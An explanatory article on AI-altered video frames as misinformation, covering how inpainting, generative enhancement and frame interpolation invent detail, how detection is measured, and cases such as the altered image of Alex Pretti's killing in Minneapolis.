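# AI-altered video frames as misinformation: how they are made, why people believe and share them, and what they do to trust

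## What counts as an AI-altered video frame

An AI-altered video frame is a still, or a run of frames, from real footage in which artificial intelligence has added, removed or changed visible content. The altered parts come from a generative model, which is software trained on a very large stock of existing images or video to produce new ones. The recording before the change is the source footage. In 2026 fact-checkers found such frames after shootings in the United States and during the war in Iran, often as a "sharpened" copy of a blurry still. They differ from a deepfake, a fabricated image or video that passes for real, because most of the picture may be authentic.

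### Why one frame stands for an event

A video is a series of still images, called frames, usually shown at 24, 25 or 30 a second. A ten-second phone clip has about 300 frames. A screenshot of the clip captures one frame and leaves out the rest, including what happened just before and after.

News pages and social media feeds rely on still images. Video platforms show one as the thumbnail for every video, and many users scroll past without seeing more. In the summer of 2026, several YouTube videos used a picture of a Moroccan officer throwing rocks at a migrant returning from Ceuta, a Spanish city on the Moroccan coast. The picture was fake, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Image NOT From Reuters Shows Moroccan Officer Throwing Rocks At Migrant* (2026), and it never appeared in the videos as a moving scene. Yet the fake image stood in for something people had filmed. At least two widely shared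 videos show someone in uniform throwing rocks down at a man climbing an embankment.

Critics of photography noticed the power of single images long before generative AI. Sontag (2004) wrote in *Memory as a Freeze-Frame* that memory's "basic unit is the single image". Stallabrass notes in *Memory and Icons* that television crews were present at two of the best-known scenes of the Vietnam War, the street execution of a prisoner and the flight of a girl burned by napalm. The photographs became famous, but few people watch the film. These are essayists' judgements, not measurements, and Stallabrass grants that photographs were easier to circulate at the time. He also thinks that the wars of the digital age have rarely produced such icons. Still, if people remember an event as one picture, altering that picture matters more than the proportion of one frame in 300 would suggest.

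### From compression to full generation

Almost no picture reaches a viewer untouched. What varies is how far the visible detail still depends on what the camera recorded.

The mildest processing happens inside the phone. Compression stores some frames whole and others as differences from their neighbours, and it discards fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. Colour correction shifts the tones. According to the *Image Processing Guidelines* of the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic examiners, a contrast adjustment that brings out shadows and highlights degrades the midtones. This processing removes information, and heavy adjustment can hide something important, but apart from blocky artefacts it adds little that was not in front of the lens.

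Enlarging a frame requires more pixels than the camera recorded, and plain interpolation computes them from the recorded ones by a fixed formula. The "nearest neighbour" method copies an adjacent pixel, bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of four, and bicubic interpolation uses sixteen. The last two can put a grey pixel between a black one and a white one. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* explains that it is a common misconception that interpolation adds detail. Courts can be wary even of these simple methods. At the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin, the judge refused to let prosecutors pinch-to-zoom on an iPad unless they could explain how the device filled in the pixels. Enlarged images are also less closely tied to the recorded event when the object is small, because at tenfold enlargement one recorded pixel may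 spread over a hundred. The same guidance therefore recommends nearest neighbour for a small object such as a weapon in a hand, since the result looks crude but doesn't suggest a shape that the camera never resolved.

AI enhancement can look like ordinary sharpening or enlargement, but it uses a generative model to add detail that the camera did not record. This is often a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. The leading American court decision on AI enhancement is *State v. Puloka* (2024), a triple-homicide case in Washington State that Resch describes in *When AI Invents the Pixels*. The defence wanted to show the jury a bystander's ten-second iPhone video that a filmmaker had enhanced with an AI tool. A forensic analyst testified for the prosecution that the tool had multiplied the number of pixels by about sixteen, and the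 judge excluded the enhanced video because it "does not show with integrity what actually happened".

Bicubic enlargement to the same size would also put fifteen computed pixels beside every recorded one, but it would calculate their values from the neighbouring pixels, whereas the AI tool takes them partly from patterns in other people's pictures. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the analyst also testified that objects in the enhanced video had not kept their original shape and colour.

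Better software will not simply remove this problem. A blurred image could have come from many different sharp originals, and the spread of those possibilities is its inherent uncertainty. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, 2024) proves that the lowest uncertainty a generative restoration model can reach rises as its output becomes more realistic. When the output has perfect visual quality, the model's uncertainty is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. A crisp result is therefore not evidence that the model has recovered the right detail.

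AI enhancement makes the fine detail in an image unreliable as evidence, even when the scene as a whole is real. A widely published image from the war in Iran showed a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti local after parachuting from a jet. The pilot had four fingers on each hand. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP, whose account appeared in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, found a Google watermark in the image, a signal that an AI tool hides in the pixels and that software can later read. They also found a blurry earlier version that appeared genuine, and a video of the same scene. The pilot was real, but AI had altered the hands. An image described as "enhanced" can also differ from the original in more than fine detail. In the same account, an AI-treated picture of a blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq showed a far larger fire and smoke column than the original.

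Inpainting changes content by design. The editor or another program draws a mask marking which pixels to replace, and the model fills that region with new material that fits its surroundings. (Outpainting does the same beyond the original edges of the picture.) Brison, Daiboo and colleagues (2025) built a research collection of such videos in *FakeParts*. To make the inpainted ones, they had a model pick out a prominent object in a real clip, traced the object through every frame, deleted it and had a second model fill the hole. The result is a partial deepfake, a mostly authentic video in which AI has changed a local region or a few frames. The clip may still be good evidence outside the mask but provides none inside it, and a viewer cannot see where the mask was.

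A model can also animate a still photograph. On February 2, 2026, a bridge under construction collapsed in China's Jiangsu province and killed five people. A video purporting to show the collapse drew more than 10,000 likes on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and a local television station in Inner Mongolia used parts of it in a news segment. The video was probably an animated construction photograph, according to Annie Lab's *Viral video of bridge collapse in Jiangsu province likely AI-generated* (2026). Its opening frame matched a photograph of the bridge except for an added waterway with ships. It showed bright daylight, although the bridge fell sixteen minutes after sunset, and the arch bent inward, which did not happen in surveillance footage of the collapse. Such a clip may start from an accurate picture of the bridge and still contain no evidence about the collapse. Brison and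 colleagues therefore class video made from a single image as a full deepfake.

Fully generated video is the most extreme case, in which a model made every pixel and no source footage exists. One example from October 2026 purported to be security camera footage of a bull shark splashing beside a dock in Florida. Its creator had labelled it as AI on TikTok and Facebook, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Security Camera Video Shows A Large Bull Shark Near Dock* (2026). Generated video can also depict a real event without using any recording of it, as does the fake surveillance footage of the Chernobyl disaster that DW's *Why are "historical" AI videos so popular?* (2026) examined.

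Two professional bodies draw their main line close to where the Washington judge did. The 2026 contest rules in World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* permit limited noise reduction and colour adjustment but ban AI enlarging tools because these introduce new information. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, publishes labels for how a picture was made. These can be included in a provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file that states where the file came from and how it was edited. IPTC (2024) labels ordinary sharpening "algorithmically-altered media" and enhancement with a generative model "edited using Generative AI". Both are commonly called sharpening, and most people who sharpen a picture will not know which kind they have used.

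### Misinformation without a liar

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person who shares it believes it. Disinformation is content that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. The distinction works well enough for a forged letter but badly for an enhanced frame, because the person who sharpens the frame is often trying to see more clearly and is then the first to believe the result.

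A clip from April 2026 shows how the two can overlap. After a shooting disrupted the White House Correspondents' Association dinner, President Trump posted low-quality security footage of a person running through a checkpoint. An X user enhanced it with AI and disclosed that the AI "made up some things to fill in the gaps". The enhancement turned an agent's cap into a beanie and put random letters on the uniforms. By the next day, a Facebook post was presenting the clip as "unedited raw security footage" (Briceño, 2026, *This isn't 'unedited raw security footage' of the White House correspondents' dinner*). The commentator Benny Johnson's copy drew more than two million views, and he added a note about the AI only later that day. The Facebook poster may have lied or may have seen only a copy without the caveat, but the clip is equally inaccurate in either case.

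The digital forensics researcher Hany Farid told AFP that AI enhancement "tends to hallucinate details", meaning it produces realistic detail with no basis in the recording. This can happen without any political purpose, as when viewers of an AI-upscaled 1980s sitcom on Netflix complained of warped faces and gibberish text, according to the International Documentary Association. In a more serious case, some users who saw an AI-sharpened still of federal agents killing Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026 saw a weapon where he held a phone. IPTC deliberately left the term "deepfake" out of its labels for the news industry because they describe how someone made a picture, not why.

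### How researchers measure detection

Suppose a viewer looks at a mixture of altered and genuine frames and judges each one. The hit rate is the share of altered frames that the viewer correctly calls altered; the remaining altered frames are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine frames that the viewer wrongly calls fake. (Studies of news headlines often count the other way round, with a false alarm meaning belief in a false headline.)

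Accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, reflects both the ability to tell real from fake and a general leaning towards one answer. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and co-authors separate the two using signal detection theory, a framework from research on perception. A later review, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026), adds "myside bias", the readiness to accept whatever suits one's own views.

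The usual measure of ability is *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of one half gives 0, larger proportions give positive numbers and smaller ones give negative numbers. For a viewer with 64% hits and 28% false alarms, z(0.64) is about 0.36 and z(0.28) is about −0.58. Subtracting the second from the first gives a *d′* of about 0.94. Someone who cannot tell the two kinds of frame apart has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a *d′* of 0. If a viewer favors neither answer and sees equal numbers of each kind, a *d′* of 1 means about 69% correct answers and a *d′* of 2 about 84%, so 0.94 is a real but modest ability.

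The table sets this viewer beside two invented ones.

| Viewer | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy if half are altered | Accuracy if 5% are altered | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls one frame in twenty fake, at random | 5% | 5% | 50% | 90.5% | 0 |
| The worked example | 64% | 28% | 68% | 71.6% | 0.94 |
| A more suspicious viewer | 82% | 49% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 0.94 |

Where altered frames are rare, the random guesser gets the best accuracy despite having no ability. The suspicious viewer catches far more fakes than the viewer in the worked example, but is no better at telling fake frames from real ones and simply calls more frames fake. When only 50 of 1,000 frames are altered, the viewer in the worked example catches 32 fakes and wrongly rejects 266 genuine frames, so roughly nine in ten of the frames this viewer distrusts are real.

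Misses raise the fear that people will take an invented detail for a record of the event. The detail may keep influencing their judgement after a correction, an effect psychologists call continued influence. False alarms raise the fear that people will doubt real footage. Alan Jagolinzer, co-chair of the Cambridge Disinformation Summit, argues in Newswav's *AI fakes on Minneapolis and Venezuela are spreading like wildfire* that false claims that a real video is a deepfake are arguably "more insidious" than belief in a fake one. The advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence in this way is called the liar's dividend. But the rates of misses and false alarms don't measure how many people come across altered frames in ordinary life, or how many change their minds because of one. People who think these fears are overstated base their case on this gap.

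## How generative tools alter real footage

The number of people who see altered frames depends partly on how easy the frames are to make. By the summer of 2026, someone with a clip on a phone could type the change they wanted and get back an edited video. The tools that do this usually run on diffusion models, and they differ mainly in how much of the source footage they keep while generating the rest.

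### Filling a hole in one picture

Inpainting is the easiest kind of edit to follow because a mask marks exactly which pixels to keep. Running a diffusion model on every pixel of a large picture is slow, so most tools first compress the picture into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers that a decoder can turn back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, each cell of the grid represents an 8-by-8 block of pixels.

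A common method is Blended Latent Diffusion, which *BrushEdit* (2024) describes as the default in popular software libraries. It needs only an ordinary image generator and a mask, with no special training. According to *InverFill* (2026), it works roughly as follows.

1. Encode the picture. The mask *M* is 1 at every pixel to replace and 0 at every pixel to keep. Call the picture *I*, with the masked region blanked out. An encoder *E* turns it into a clean latent, *z₀* = *E*(*I*), and the tool shrinks *M* to a smaller mask *m* that fits the latent grid.
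2. Add noise. The process counts down from step *t* = *T*, where the latent is almost pure noise, to *t* = 0, where it is clean. For any step the tool can compute a copy of the original with the right amount of noise: *kₜ* = √*ᾱₜ* · *z₀* + √(1 − *ᾱₜ*) · *ε*. Here *ε* is random noise, and *ᾱₜ* is a preset number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much of the original survives. When *ᾱₜ* is 0.25, the original remains at half strength.
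3. Denoise under a prompt. The model takes the current latent *zₜ*, the step number and a text prompt *c*, such as "empty pavement", and returns a slightly cleaner latent, *gₜ₋₁*.
4. Put the kept part back. The tool computes *zₜ₋₁* = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *kₜ₋₁* + *m* ⊙ *gₜ₋₁*, where ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. Outside the mask *m* is 0, which leaves only the original. Inside it *m* is 1, which leaves only generated material. The result goes into the next round of denoising.
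5. Decode. When *t* reaches 0, a decoder turns the latent back into pixels.

*RePaint* (2022) had already described the fourth step for models that work directly on pixels. The step is meant to hide the join between the real image and the new material. The model's input includes the real surroundings at every round, so the new material can continue their lines and colours. If a tool instead generated a separate picture and pasted part of it in at the end, kerbs and shadows would stop at the edge of the patch.

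The tool bases the fill on the surroundings, the prompt, random noise and what the model learned in training. None of the five steps above gives it information about what the removed object was hiding. If a man was standing in front of an open door, the tool may replace him with a closed door or a wall.

*BrushEdit* reports that blending often fails to preserve the unmasked part of the picture, partly because shrinking the mask makes it inaccurate. When the mask's edge cuts through an eight-by-eight block of pixels, the shrunken mask either includes some pixels that should stay or leaves out some that should be replaced. Encoding and decoding also change fine detail across the whole picture, unless the tool pastes the original pixels back over the unmasked area. Instead of blending, some developers retrain the model with the mask and the masked picture as extra inputs, which takes more computing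 and must be repeated for each new base model.

### What video adds

A ten-second clip needs about 300 masks, one per frame, which are tedious to draw by hand. Editors usually click on the object in one frame and let a segmentation model, such as Meta's SAM 2, track its outline through the rest. In *EffectErase*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed points on key frames of their training videos, used SAM 2 to carry the outline forward, and then checked and corrected the masks themselves.

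The next problem is flicker. A model that filled each frame separately would generate a slightly different wall thirty times a second, and the filled area would shimmer. Video diffusion models therefore process the frames of a short clip together. They use a mechanism called attention, in which the calculation for each patch of the picture draws on other patches in the same frame and in earlier and later frames. This lets the model use real details from elsewhere in the clip. If a pedestrian walks past a shop sign, for example, the model can fill in the covered part of the sign from frames where it is visible. The model has to invent only what the camera never recorded, but a viewer can't tell which parts those are.

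Fast-moving objects are harder to remove from footage. Wu, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *EffectLearner* that video encoders compress time as well as space, so several frames share one position in the compressed (latent) representation. A mask taken from a single frame can therefore miss places the object occupied in the others, leaving traces of it in the video. They combine the masks from all the frames in the group to cover the object's whole path. During training, they also penalise the model when its output changes from frame to frame in ways the real footage does not.

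An object also affects the picture outside its own outline. If a car is erased but its shadow remains, the result looks wrong even to someone who cannot say why. A model can learn about shadows from videos of the same scene with and without the object, but film crews can rarely repeat a busy street exactly. In *ROSE*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead used a video game engine, in which they could remove an object and render the scene again. They made 16,678 pairs of six-second videos, covering shadows, reflections, mirrors, light sources and see-through objects.

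Two design choices help the model find these traces. ROSE leaves the object in the video it receives, because the appearance of a red car helps it locate the car's red reflection in a puddle. Earlier tools blanked out the object first, as in the first step above. The researchers also trained the model to predict a map of the pixels that differ by more than a small threshold between the two versions of each scene.

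On computer-rendered test scenes with mirrors, ROSE reproduced the true background more closely than five earlier tools did. It scored 28.3 decibels, while the best of the others scored 22.6. (A score ten decibels higher means a tenth of the squared error.) The researchers rendered the scenes themselves, so the test favours ROSE, which was trained on similar material.

EffectErase used more real footage. Fu and colleagues filmed 293 scenes with fixed cameras, once with the object and once without, and added rendered scenes to reach 60,000 pairs, or about 145 hours. They included objects that deform their surroundings, as when someone leans on a curtain or walks through grass. Their main idea was to train removal and insertion together. Taking a person out of a scene and putting the person in should change the same pixels, so each task gives the model information about the other. The model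 receives the full video and the mask for removal, and the empty background and a cut-out of the object for insertion. Insertion was included to improve removal, but a user can also switch the finished model to insertion and add an object to a real scene, together with the shadow it would have cast.

An object can affect a scene in ways that, unlike its shadow or reflection, do not move with it. If the middle tiles are removed from a video of falling dominoes, an ordinary inpainting tool still shows the last tiles falling, though nothing pushes them. *VOID* (Motamed, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Netflix and Sofia University for such cases. The user clicks on the object, and a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) lists the other things its removal would affect and predicts where they would go. The tool turns this into a mask with four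 values: the object, the area affected by its absence, the overlap between the two, and everything to leave unchanged. A video diffusion model then generates the new course of events. If things have to fall or change direction, a second pass keeps their shapes from bending as they move. The training data were about 1,900 pairs of simulated collisions and 4,500 pairs built from recordings of people handling objects.

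Motamed and colleagues asked 25 people to compare VOID with six other tools. Each person saw five scenes from a set of 75 real videos and chose the version that best reflected how the scene should look without the removed object.

| Tool | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VOID | 81 | 64.8% |
| Runway (Aleph) | 23 | 18.4% |
| Generative Omnimatte | 14 | 11.2% |
| DiffuEraser | 5 | 4.0% |
| ROSE | 2 | 1.6% |
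| MiniMax-Remover | 0 | 0% |
| ProPainter | 0 | 0% |

Runway's Aleph, a commercial editor that takes typed requests, came second even though the researchers told it what should happen after the removal. The margin is wide, but the study is small, and VOID's developers ran it using the kind of scenes VOID was built for. Participants were also only picking the best of seven videos, and they had seen the original and knew that something was missing. Their choices therefore don't show whether someone who hadn't seen the original would believe the clip was real.

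VOID changes what an edited clip can prove, because it also invents the behaviour of things that were really there. With simple inpainting, the part of the video outside the mask remains a record of the event. But when VOID removes a man holding a guitar, it shows the guitar dropping to the floor, which never happened.

### Editing by typed request

Instruction-based editors don't require a mask. The user supplies a clip and a written instruction, such as "make the shirt red", and the model has to infer which pixels to change.

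*SemantiScene-Edit* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. A vision-language model takes in sample frames and the instruction, then passes a summary to a video diffusion model. The diffusion model starts from pure noise. At every denoising step, it receives the source clip's latent alongside the noisy one, which gives it the layout, faces and movement. The system has no equivalent of the fourth inpainting step, which puts the original back, so the decoder generates the whole clip, including signs, hands and bystanders that nobody asked to change. If the system works well, these look the same as before, but they have still been redrawn, so a viewer can't treat any region as untouched.

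To learn to edit video from instructions, a model needs examples that each contain a source clip, an instruction and the correctly edited clip. Hardly any exist in ordinary video collections, so Chen and colleagues made more than 1.2 million of them with other AI tools. For removals, one model located the chosen object, SAM 2 traced it and a third model erased it. Swapping the source and edited clips turns a removal into an addition, so each pair could be used twice. After the swap, the original recording is the clip the model must learn to produce, so it learns to add objects by imitating real footage of them.

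For replacements and changes of colour or material, the researchers instead used an image editor to alter the first frame and an animation model to carry the change through the clip. The tools did not always follow the instructions, so a vision-language model then rewrote each one to match the actual change. Automatic filters discarded examples with flicker, blur, bad edges or unrequested changes. This left 400,000 additions, 400,000 removals and slightly more than 400,000 replacements and other changes.

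Google added generative video editing to several consumer products in 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* announced a model that edits video through conversation, with each request building on the last, in the Gemini app, the video tool Flow and YouTube Shorts. In July the company added it to Google Photos, where Video Remix can relight a dark clip or swap its background (Ammon News, *Google Photos adds a new AI ‘Video Remix’ tool*, 2026). A week later it reached Google Vids, a video editor for office users. Luk's *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates* (2026) presented this as editing in "everyday language". Bonggolto's *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* (2026) reported that users could change a background, improve the lighting or add effects without using a timeline.

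When Omni launched in Vids, Google did not at first let people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Texas or Illinois use it to edit "non-AI videos", though people elsewhere could (Google, 2026). Omni's output carries an invisible watermark (PhoneArena, *Google's newest AI model lets you edit video*, 2026).

A company can set such conditions on its own service, but other editing tools are free to download. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoVEBench*, timed eight open-source tools on a single data-centre chip, using small 41-frame clips. The fastest, Kiwi, took 27 seconds per clip, or about two-thirds of a second per frame, while the slowest took nearly nine minutes per clip.

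### Sharpening a blur

AI enhancement invents detail even when the user only wants a clearer view, and simple arithmetic shows why.

Suppose an object in someone's hand covers 6 by 10 pixels of a frame, and a tool enlarges it eight times in each direction. The camera recorded 60 brightness values, but the enlarged object is 48 by 80 pixels and needs 3,840. A camera pixel records roughly the average brightness of a small patch of the scene, so each recorded value determines only the average of one 8-by-8 block of pixels in the enlarged image. If a block has to average 100, all its pixels can be 100, or half can be 60 and half 140, with a hard edge between them running in any direction. The problem is under-determined, meaning that the recorded values rule out many possible images but an enormous number still fit.

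A tool must still output one picture when many are possible, and *Hallucination Score* (2025), a paper from Samsung and the University of Waterloo, describes two ways of doing this. Older enlargement models were trained to minimise their average error, which leads them to blend all the possible pictures. The blend is blurry, but the blur is a fair sign that the detail is unknown. Generative models instead produce a sharp version of just one possibility. The result looks far better, but it can be "sharp and detailed, yet completely incorrect".

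Bayes' rule makes the choice explicit. Write *y* for the recorded pixels and *x* for a candidate sharp picture:

P(*x* | *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*) × P(*x*)

The left side is the probability of the candidate scene given the recording. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the candidate would have produced the recorded pixels, and P(*x*) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand. At 6 by 10 pixels, a dark phone and a dark pistol may produce almost the same 60 values. P(*y* | *x*) is then nearly equal for both, and only P(*x*) can favor one over the other. A generative model learns P(*x*) from its training pictures. Suppose that in pictures of similar scenes, phones were twice as common as pistols. A model that had learned those proportions exactly would draw a phone two-thirds of the time and a pistol one-third of the time, with equally crisp edges. Neither image would contain any information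 from the scene about which object was there.

Shrinking an AI-enlarged frame and comparing it with the original exposes added detail that contradicts the recording, such as a bright patch where the original has a dark one. But the comparison can't show whether an object was a phone or a pistol if both shrink to the same blur.

According to *Hallucination Score*, several recent models first extract features or descriptive tags from the blurred picture and use them to guide the generation. The tags are often wrong. If a tag identifies a dark shape as a weapon, the model can then draw a detailed weapon. Something similar may happen when a user types a description of the scene into a general-purpose image editor. A tool that regenerates the whole picture can also introduce errors outside the blurred area. In the Pretti frame, which PolitiFact traced to Google's Gemini, one officer had no head.

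The most direct measurements of invented detail come from Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*. They shrank 90 photographs from 512 to 128 pixels a side and had six generative models enlarge each one again, producing 540 pictures. Then 200 people compared these with the originals and rated the invented detail in each from 1 to 5, ignoring differences in sharpness alone. Invented detail included content the model had added and real content that had disappeared or changed.

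Ryou and colleagues found that the standard automatic measures of image quality hardly predicted these ratings. The best of them reached a correlation of about 0.3, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, and one popular measure of how good a picture looks scored almost exactly 0. In one example, a measure of pixel error gave the better score to a version in which a building had turned into a rock formation. A new measure, based on asking a vision-language model detailed questions about the enhanced picture and the true photograph, did much better, at 0.62 to 0.68. But someone looking at an enhanced news picture seldom has the true photograph. The enlargement was also milder than in the phone example, with 16 output pixels for each recorded one instead of 64.

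When the recording contains no information about the part in question, enhancement becomes inpainting, as when users ask a chatbot to remove a mask from someone's face. Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, discuss a picture of a masked federal agent that users "unmasked" with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok had no other information about the agent's face, so it generated statistically plausible features. The visible eyes and forehead may narrow the possibilities a little, but a great many people have similar eyes and different lower faces.

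### Inventing the moments between frames

A camera running at 30 frames a second records nothing between one frame and the next. To slow the footage down smoothly, software has to create the missing frames, a process called frame interpolation. If someone slows a 300-frame clip eightfold, the software adds seven frames in each of the 299 gaps, so the result has 300 recorded frames and 2,093 generated ones.

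Traditional methods create an in-between frame by estimating how each part of the picture moved between two real frames and shifting it part of the way, as *FC-VFI* (2026) explains. Diffusion methods generate the in-between frames from noise, using the two real frames as guides. In one common design, which *SNM-VFI* (2026) describes, the model works from the first and last frames separately and merges the two results at each denoising step. The output often looks convincing, but *FC-VFI* notes that it can contain distorted shapes.

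Most things move a short way in a nearly straight line over a thirtieth of a second, so a model's guess at the missing frames will usually be close. The guess gets worse as the gap between real frames grows. *LumosFlow* (2025) measured the average distance between the movement its model predicted and the reference movement. This error was about 0.8 when the model had to supply three frames between each real pair, and 4.7 when it had to supply 23.

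A security camera that saves two frames a second might show a man's hand at his side in one frame and held out in the next. He may have raised it directly or reached into his jacket first. A model that generates the frames in between to slow the footage down will tend to show whichever movement is more typical of its training videos. If two people moved during the same half second, the recording does not show who moved first, but the slowed-down version will show an order anyway. The genuine frames at either end may make the invented ones between them more persuasive.

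### Where the tools still fail

The research groups behind these tools mostly tested them on their own material. *BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding test of object removal, using 180 pairs of videos with and without an object. The team filmed real scenes from a tripod for half the pairs and used Google's video model Veo 3 for the rest. Their masks covered the object but deliberately left out its shadow, reflection and other traces, so each tool had to detect those itself.

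An AI model scored each result on how well the tool had erased the object and how well it had erased the object's traces. Its scores agreed with human ratings nearly as well as the human raters agreed with one another. EffectErase came first on both measures, with 4.0 for objects and 3.2 for traces. ROSE scored 3.8 and 2.9. Eight of the ten tools did worse on the traces than on the object. On average, the six best tools had the most trouble removing steam, followed by physical after-effects such as footprints, ripples and displaced objects. They did better with shadows and reflections, but often left those behind too. The test did not include VOID.

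The results also show why a good-looking repair is poor evidence of a correct one. DiffuEraser came closest to the true background pixel by pixel, but three other tools removed the traces more completely. When the object was made of glass, some of the background was visible through it, but many tools discarded that information by blanking out the masked region before generating a replacement.

To test instruction-based editing, Wu, Wang and colleagues wrote 626 requests for 416 real videos. Each request contained about three changes, often to different things, such as a person's clothes, the background and the camera movement. An edit counted as a success only if the model carried it out and the result looked realistic. The best model, Wan2.7, succeeded 56.9% of the time, and the commercial model HappyHorse 1.0 reached 55.2%. No open-source model got much above 30%.

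Open-source models often ignored part of an editing request. Commercial models followed instructions better but produced impossible movements, or objects that looked stuck onto the scene. Models also changed things they should have left alone. Splitting a request into separate steps lowered the average success rate from 30.6% to 23.7%, because later edits overwrote earlier ones and small errors piled up. Longer clips were also harder to edit.

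These figures probably understate how well the tools would perform on the edits that matter most for misinformation. Wu, Wang and colleagues made their requests complicated because simple, isolated edits had become too easy to reveal differences between the best commercial models. A misleading frame may need only one change, such as putting an object in someone's hand or removing a person from a crowd. Many of the remaining faults are also in movement, such as flicker, drifting shapes or a ball that curves for no reason, and these don't show in a screenshot of the edited video.

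## Cases in which altered frames were taken as genuine

A visible mistake in a picture does not always stop people from believing it. On the Senate floor in January 2026, a US senator displayed an AI-enhanced video frame of a killing, although one of the federal agents in the frame had no head. His staff had found the picture online and thought it was a photo of the scene.

### Two edits made without generative AI

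Much simpler edits had misled people before. On November 7, 2018, an intern at a White House press conference tried to take the microphone from the CNN reporter Jim Acosta, and their arms touched as he held on to it. An editor at the conspiracy site Infowars posted a close-up in which Acosta's arm appeared to chop down on hers. Press secretary Sarah Sanders reposted it that night to defend the suspension of his press pass. By the next day, journalists and video analysts had compared the clip with the broadcast and reported that it had repeated frames and a faster arm movement. The editor said he had only zoomed in on an animated image from another site, and that any difference came from converting the file.

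In May 2019 someone slowed a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to about three-quarters of its speed and adjusted the pitch of her voice, so that she sounded drunk. A Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted the video, which soon had more than two million views. The Washington Post exposed the change by comparing the video with the original recording. Facebook reduced the video's distribution but did not remove it.

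Unlike AI enhancement, these edits put nothing in the picture that the camera had not recorded. They changed the timing of real footage.

### The frame of Alex Pretti's killing

On January 24, 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. According to The New York Times' *False Posts and Altered Images Distort Views of Minnesota Shooting* (2026), authenticated footage shows him stepping in front of a woman whom an agent was pepper-spraying. Agents restrained him. One took away a pistol, which he had a permit to carry and had not drawn, and another shot him repeatedly in the back. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs the immigration agencies, said that Pretti had approached officers with a handgun and that they fired in self-defence, but videos from several angles show a phone in his hand.

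The altered image was made from a bystander's video, probably filmed by a woman in a pink coat who appears in other people's recordings. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, found the original frame 1 minute and 3 seconds into a copy that Drop Site News posted on the day of the shooting. The frame is dark, and enlarging it shows only indistinct shapes.

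Someone used Google's Gemini to turn those shapes into a sharp picture. In it, the kneeling agent is missing his head and both hands. Another agent's hand, with a visible wedding band, appears where his head should be. A boot at the edge of the frame became something like a block of muddy ice. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reports further errors identified by Oren Etzioni, founder of the detection group TrueMedia. The kneeling agent's rifle was partly sunk into the ground, and the ground was bare, granular asphalt, whereas videos of the scene show a paved road covered in dirt and snow.

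None of the fact-checkers who examined the picture said who made it. By January 25 it was circulating on Facebook with the caption "It's on video and here is a freeze frame". An X user proposed it for the cover of Time magazine. Raymond "Tony" Thomas, a retired US general, posted it on X in response to statements by Attorney General Pam Bondi and White House official Stephen Miller, who had called Pretti "a would-be assassin". Thomas added no caption, so it is unclear whether he meant to support or rebut them.

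In Britain, the former Sky News presenter Kay Burley shared an AI-enhanced picture of the Minneapolis shooting, calling it a "deeply troubling image". When someone replied that AI had generated it, she answered, "Words matter. Like the difference between photo and image." People shared the picture thousands of times, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026).

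Roley (2026), in *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations*, reported that some users posted the picture to condemn the agents' use of force, while others said it proved that Pretti was pulling out a weapon. The headless agent makes the picture easy to recognise in both kinds of post. People could interpret it either way partly because the model had sharpened almost everything except the disputed object. To Roley, the item in Pretti's right hand was still a blur, while Briceño thought it resembled a handgun.

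One of the two readings was more wrong than the other. Genuine videos show Pretti falling to the ground beside an agent with a handgun, so the picture's general layout was right, though its details were unreliable. The claim that he was drawing a weapon was false, because frame-by-frame review established that an agent in a grey coat, outside the picture, had already taken Pretti's gun by the moment shown.

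Other altered pictures of the scene supported only one side. The New York Times described one that showed Pretti pointing a gun at an agent. It also described a picture, supposedly sharpened with Gemini, in which Pretti's face had changed and a gun had disappeared from an agent's hand. That picture led to more argument about what had happened. Snopes set two clear fakes beside the blurry frame. So people who said they had seen "the photo" of Pretti's last moments may have seen different pictures.

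Correcting a picture like this is awkward because so much of it is real. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026), Hany Farid explained that someone who tells a friend the picture is fake may seem to be siding with the federal agents, even if they mean only that software altered it.

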